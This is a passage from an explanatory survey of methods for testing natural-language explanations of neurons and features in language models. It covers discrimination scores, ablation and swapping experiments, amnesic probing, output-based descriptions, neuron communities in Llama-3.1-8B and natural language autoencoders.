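Detection can't reveal this problem because it tests one feature at a time. If two features activate on the same texts and have the same explanation, they must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature f with its closest neighbours:

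1. Find the k features whose active texts overlap most with those of f, as measured by IoU.
2. For each neighbour g, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
3. Show the judge both texts and the explanation of f, and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f.

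With the suggested values of k = 8 and m = 4, this takes 32 pairs, or 64 judgements, per feature.

Suppose f responds to plural nouns in algebra texts and g to plural nouns in news reports. The explanation "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess, and the score should be about 0.5. The explanation "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. Ties need to receive half credit, as they do in AUROC, but the proposed formula leaves this out.

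McCann also suggests a correction that takes less computation, which divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share it. This is hard to defend, because a "plural nouns" label shared by 101 features would fall from 0.95 to about 0.009, while a unique but useless label would keep its score of 0.50. Changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would also avoid the penalty. McCann has not yet tried either correction with a judge, so nobody knows how existing explanations would score.

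### When sharing a label is a fault

If two units respond to the same thing, they should have the same label. Defining a unit's concept as its best match allows several units to share a concept. A language model also passes information from layer to layer, so we would expect to find features for plural nouns in several layers. Of the 106 labels that McCann found on more than one feature, 60 appear in at least two layers. The layer and index number already identify a feature, so its label doesn't need to be unique.

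The discrimination score doesn't allow for this. Suppose f and g are each active on 100 texts and share 98 of them. Their IoU is 98 / 102, or 0.96, and only 2 texts activate f alone. Those 2 are probably borderline cases, so even an accurate explanation couldn't score much above 0.5. If f and g share only 60 texts, their IoU is 60 / 140, or 0.43, and 40 texts activate f alone. A low score then suggests that the explanation leaves something out. The score should therefore be reported with the features' IoU, and a low score should count against an explanation only when the features differ meaningfully.

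The notes with the human labels show that both situations may occur. Some features labelled "plural nouns" were active in algebra or scientific texts, which a longer label could have mentioned. According to their notes, others had no such restriction and might be near duplicates.

Some notes describe a feature's effect on the model's output, such as making "are" or "were" more likely. Two features can activate on exactly the same plural nouns while only one of them affects the verb. "Plural nouns" then correctly describes what activates both, but no score based on their activations can show this difference.

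## Testing what a neuron does by intervening on it

Whether a feature makes "are" more likely depends on how later layers use it, but a similarity score is calculated without those layers. Even if a neuron detects plural nouns perfectly, later layers might not use its output, or might get the same information from another neuron. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat an automatically written explanation as evidence of correlation only, however well it predicts activations on new text. To find out what a neuron does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the model's output changes.

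### Ablation, swapping and steering

Researchers intervene on a neuron in three main ways. Ablation fixes the neuron's activation at zero or another constant. Swapping runs the network on one input but gives the neuron the activation it had on another. Steering holds the activation at a chosen value, usually a high one, to see what the network produces.

These tests can disagree about the same neuron. Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 after a plural noun and 0 after a singular one. The model writes "are" if the sum of their outputs reaches a threshold, and "is" otherwise.

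| Change to neuron A | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 after a plural noun | still "are" | changes to "is" |
| Set A to 1 after a singular noun | changes to "are" | still "is" |

With a threshold of 1, ablating A has no effect because B is enough, but steering A changes the verb. With a threshold of 2, the results are reversed. A has the same activations in both models, so any label gets the same score in both.

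Ablation shows whether the output depends on the neuron when everything else stays the same. It is weak evidence of what the activation represents, because an output can get worse for many reasons. Swapping is a more specific test, because it uses a value that the neuron takes on real inputs and we can predict a particular new output. Steering shows what the neuron can promote, but often at activations that no ordinary input produces.

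The effect of ablation also depends on the constant used. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Zero is a common value for a ReLU unit, which may be why it disrupted later layers less.

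An intervention that changes the output can still be hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe three common problems: the intervention affects several behaviours at once, it works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features affect the same behaviour.

### One set of explanations, two kinds of test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations both by observing neurons and by intervening on them. The explanations came from Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of these explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of them at random.

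For the observational test, the researchers interpreted each explanation as the claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To check for activations outside the explanation, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

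On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and the explanations fit 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire. These figures are recall and precision, respectively, when the neuron is treated as the detector, though Huang and colleagues swap the two names. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

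The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues had mainly tried to explain strong activations. Still, a neuron that doesn't fire on "Thursday" is a poor detector of days of the week. The explanations had scored well before partly because half of the test inputs came from those that activated the neuron most strongly. F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the original score, but all 300 original scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

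Some explanations were also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks whose answers depend on the concept. If a neuron represents years, for instance, its activation should matter when the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The test has three steps:

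1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "2001" instead of "2024".

The score is the share of input pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing dates, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. The concepts they involved appear in about 80,000 of the explanations.

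A single neuron may be too small a part of the network to change an answer, so Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by the scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, by how strongly each neuron's activations in the test inputs correlated with the concept, and at random. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of each ranking, up to all the neurons.

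On most tasks, the neurons chosen using their explanations did about as well as random ones, and they did better only for numbers. The neurons chosen by correlation did far better than both. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by correlation produced about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

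These results are stronger evidence against the written explanations than against similarity scores in general. Neurons whose activations matched the concept on the task's own inputs tended to matter for the task, but the explanations did not identify them. The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs. Even so, someone who wanted to edit how the model handles verb tense would have done about as well choosing neurons at random as using the explanations.

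### Are selective neurons the important ones?

Morcos and colleagues had already questioned the link between a neuron's responses and its importance. They measured how selective each unit was for one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test data increased.

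Selectivity did not predict this damage well. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as edges or fur.

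Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its average accuracy. They took an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses come to only about 0.1 points.

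For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 changes will often look large by chance, but the classes that lost the most accuracy usually fit what the unit responded to. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls did the most damage to "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring". Removing a more selective unit also tended to do more damage to its worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity didn't predict the damage to overall accuracy, so the two studies' measurements are consistent, but the studies differ on which kind of damage shows that a unit is important.

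Later work intervened during training instead of on trained networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablating one unit can mislead if other units carry the same signal, and can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. The training penalty that Leavitt and Morcos used avoids both problems. Networks trained with it largely did without selective neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons matter for learning during the first passes through the training data, so a network may rely on them early and need them less once training is complete.

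### Removing information that a probe can read

A concept can be easy to read from a whole layer without affecting the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the activations just before the output, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

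Linear classifiers could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. But removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The result was similar for the ends of phrases. Removing detailed parts of speech, such as "plural noun", however, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could read a property was almost unrelated to how much removing it affected word prediction, although six is a small sample.

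In this test, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, which made the task easy. When those words were hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use this information, so removing it at the end would be too late to have an effect.

The large drops for other properties were less reliable than they looked, because the method removes hundreds of directions, which can destroy much unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with mean projection. Mean projection removes just one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and the average for the other classes. The table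 shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before anything was removed.

| Information removed | Original method | Equally many random directions | Mean projection | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

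For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so those drops aren't evidence that BERT uses the information. With mean projection, the drops were much smaller but clearly exceeded those from removing random directions. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use, gave the same pattern with even smaller drops. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data to retest the phrase boundaries. Their results support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but also show that an ablation needs a random control of the same size.

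### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Instead of checking whether an input-based label also describes a unit's effect, researchers can write the label from the effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to do this for language models:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the direction that the unit adds to the model's activations by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token. This gives the tokens that the unit would promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output.
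- **TokenChange** holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

A language model then turns the resulting list of tokens into a description. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it omits the effects of later layers on the unit's signal. TokenChange includes those effects because it intervenes on the unit.

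The two kinds of description can differ considerably. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, so an input-based label might be "competitive business". Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither description alone would suggest.

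They tested the descriptions on thousands of SAE features and neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average than the other five. In the output test, they steered the unit and two random units while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

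Descriptions based on top-activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Even then, the judge was right only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 45% to 50% of the time for units in MLP blocks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

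They also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based description was more general. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection. A label should therefore state whether it describes what activates the unit or what the unit promotes.

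Output-based descriptions can also suggest inputs to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that had never activated on a large collection of text and tested each with up to 1,600 prompts based on the tokens it promoted or suppressed. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP blocks. With so many attempts per feature, the descriptions may have contributed little to some successes, but a feature that seems dead may still activate on an input missing from the collection.

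### Neurons that are necessary and sufficient together

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for small groups of neurons that carry out the same function across many prompts. They first estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next token in each of ten million prompts. Then they grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often and tested these groups, which they call communities, on new prompts.

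The tests compare the model's predictions before and after an intervention. Let p be the probabilities that the intact model gives to each possible next token, and q the probabilities after the intervention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero if the model's predictions don't change. If the intact model gives one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.2 means that the altered model gives that token a probability of 82%, a divergence of 0.7 means 50%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1% (using natural logarithms).

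For a prompt x, a community C and a set of layers S, Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero in three different ways:

| Test | Neurons removed in layers S | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the community | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency of the community | all except the community and the always-active neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Necessity of the layers | all except the always-active neurons | at least 0.7 |

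The always-active neurons are the 17 that are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. The third test is needed because any community would look sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction. "Removed" refers only to MLP neurons in the chosen layers, so the rest of the model keeps working.

One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The intact model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

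Shilov and colleagues tested the community of six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They also removed all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers except the community and four always-active neurons. The median divergence was 0.053, so these ten neurons were enough to preserve most predictions.

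The community is also specific to "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in "an". This percentage resembles precision, except that a prompt counts when the neurons matter for the prediction, not when they are active.

The researchers removed every possible combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts to see what each one contributes. All other neurons in these layers were already off, except the always-active ones.

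| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it acts alone, but removing it from the full group has almost no effect because the other five can replace it. Someone who ablated only this neuron would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with "an". Finding no effect from ablating a single neuron therefore doesn't refute its label, because it shows only that the model can do without that neuron while the others are working.

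Redundancy may also explain why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed an answer. It accounts less well for the poor results of the explanations they tested, since large groups of neurons chosen by those explanations mostly did no better than random groups. Not every community is redundant, either. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

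This method leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Using communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Even on those prompts, the explanation covers only those layers. Some communities will also pass by luck, because the method tries many groups and combinations of layers. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, the resulting groups still explained about 3% of prompts.

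The true figure may be higher than 10.3%, because the method may miss communities that exist. For example, it uses only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that process the numbers in "2 + 5 =" before the model reaches the equals sign. It is also biased towards frequent behaviours. Of the communities that a language model classified, the largest group (42%) dealt with common phrases such as "each other".

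### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

Some methods avoid the work of intervening by checking whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct an activation. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use two adapted copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in a few English sentences, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those sentences. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

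Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that this doesn't test whether a description is true. In their example, the first half of a description is that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second half is that it reflects a decision by the model to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction will be just as good if the second half is removed, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

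Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording of the second half can affect the reconstruction, but wording that brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation raises the score whether or not it is true. They cite an experiment in which the Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction if it is close enough to the truth. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't include claims about what the model was doing.

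Intervening on a neuron can support a label's claim about the neuron's role, which a test based on activations can't do. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one in Claude Haiku 3.5, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the feature had played no part in finding the capital, the swap should not have changed the answer.

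The Anthropic researchers recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They did this in their own case studies. In one, the description of an activation suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

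Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine and reporting claims about a state's role separately from the text that identifies it. To test a claim, researchers would edit it and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

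Confirming what a state represents is hardest for the claims that matter most for safety, such as "the model believes it is being tested". Steering can show that a state affects the model's behavior in tests. But a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" could have the same effect, and nobody has an independent record of what the model believes.
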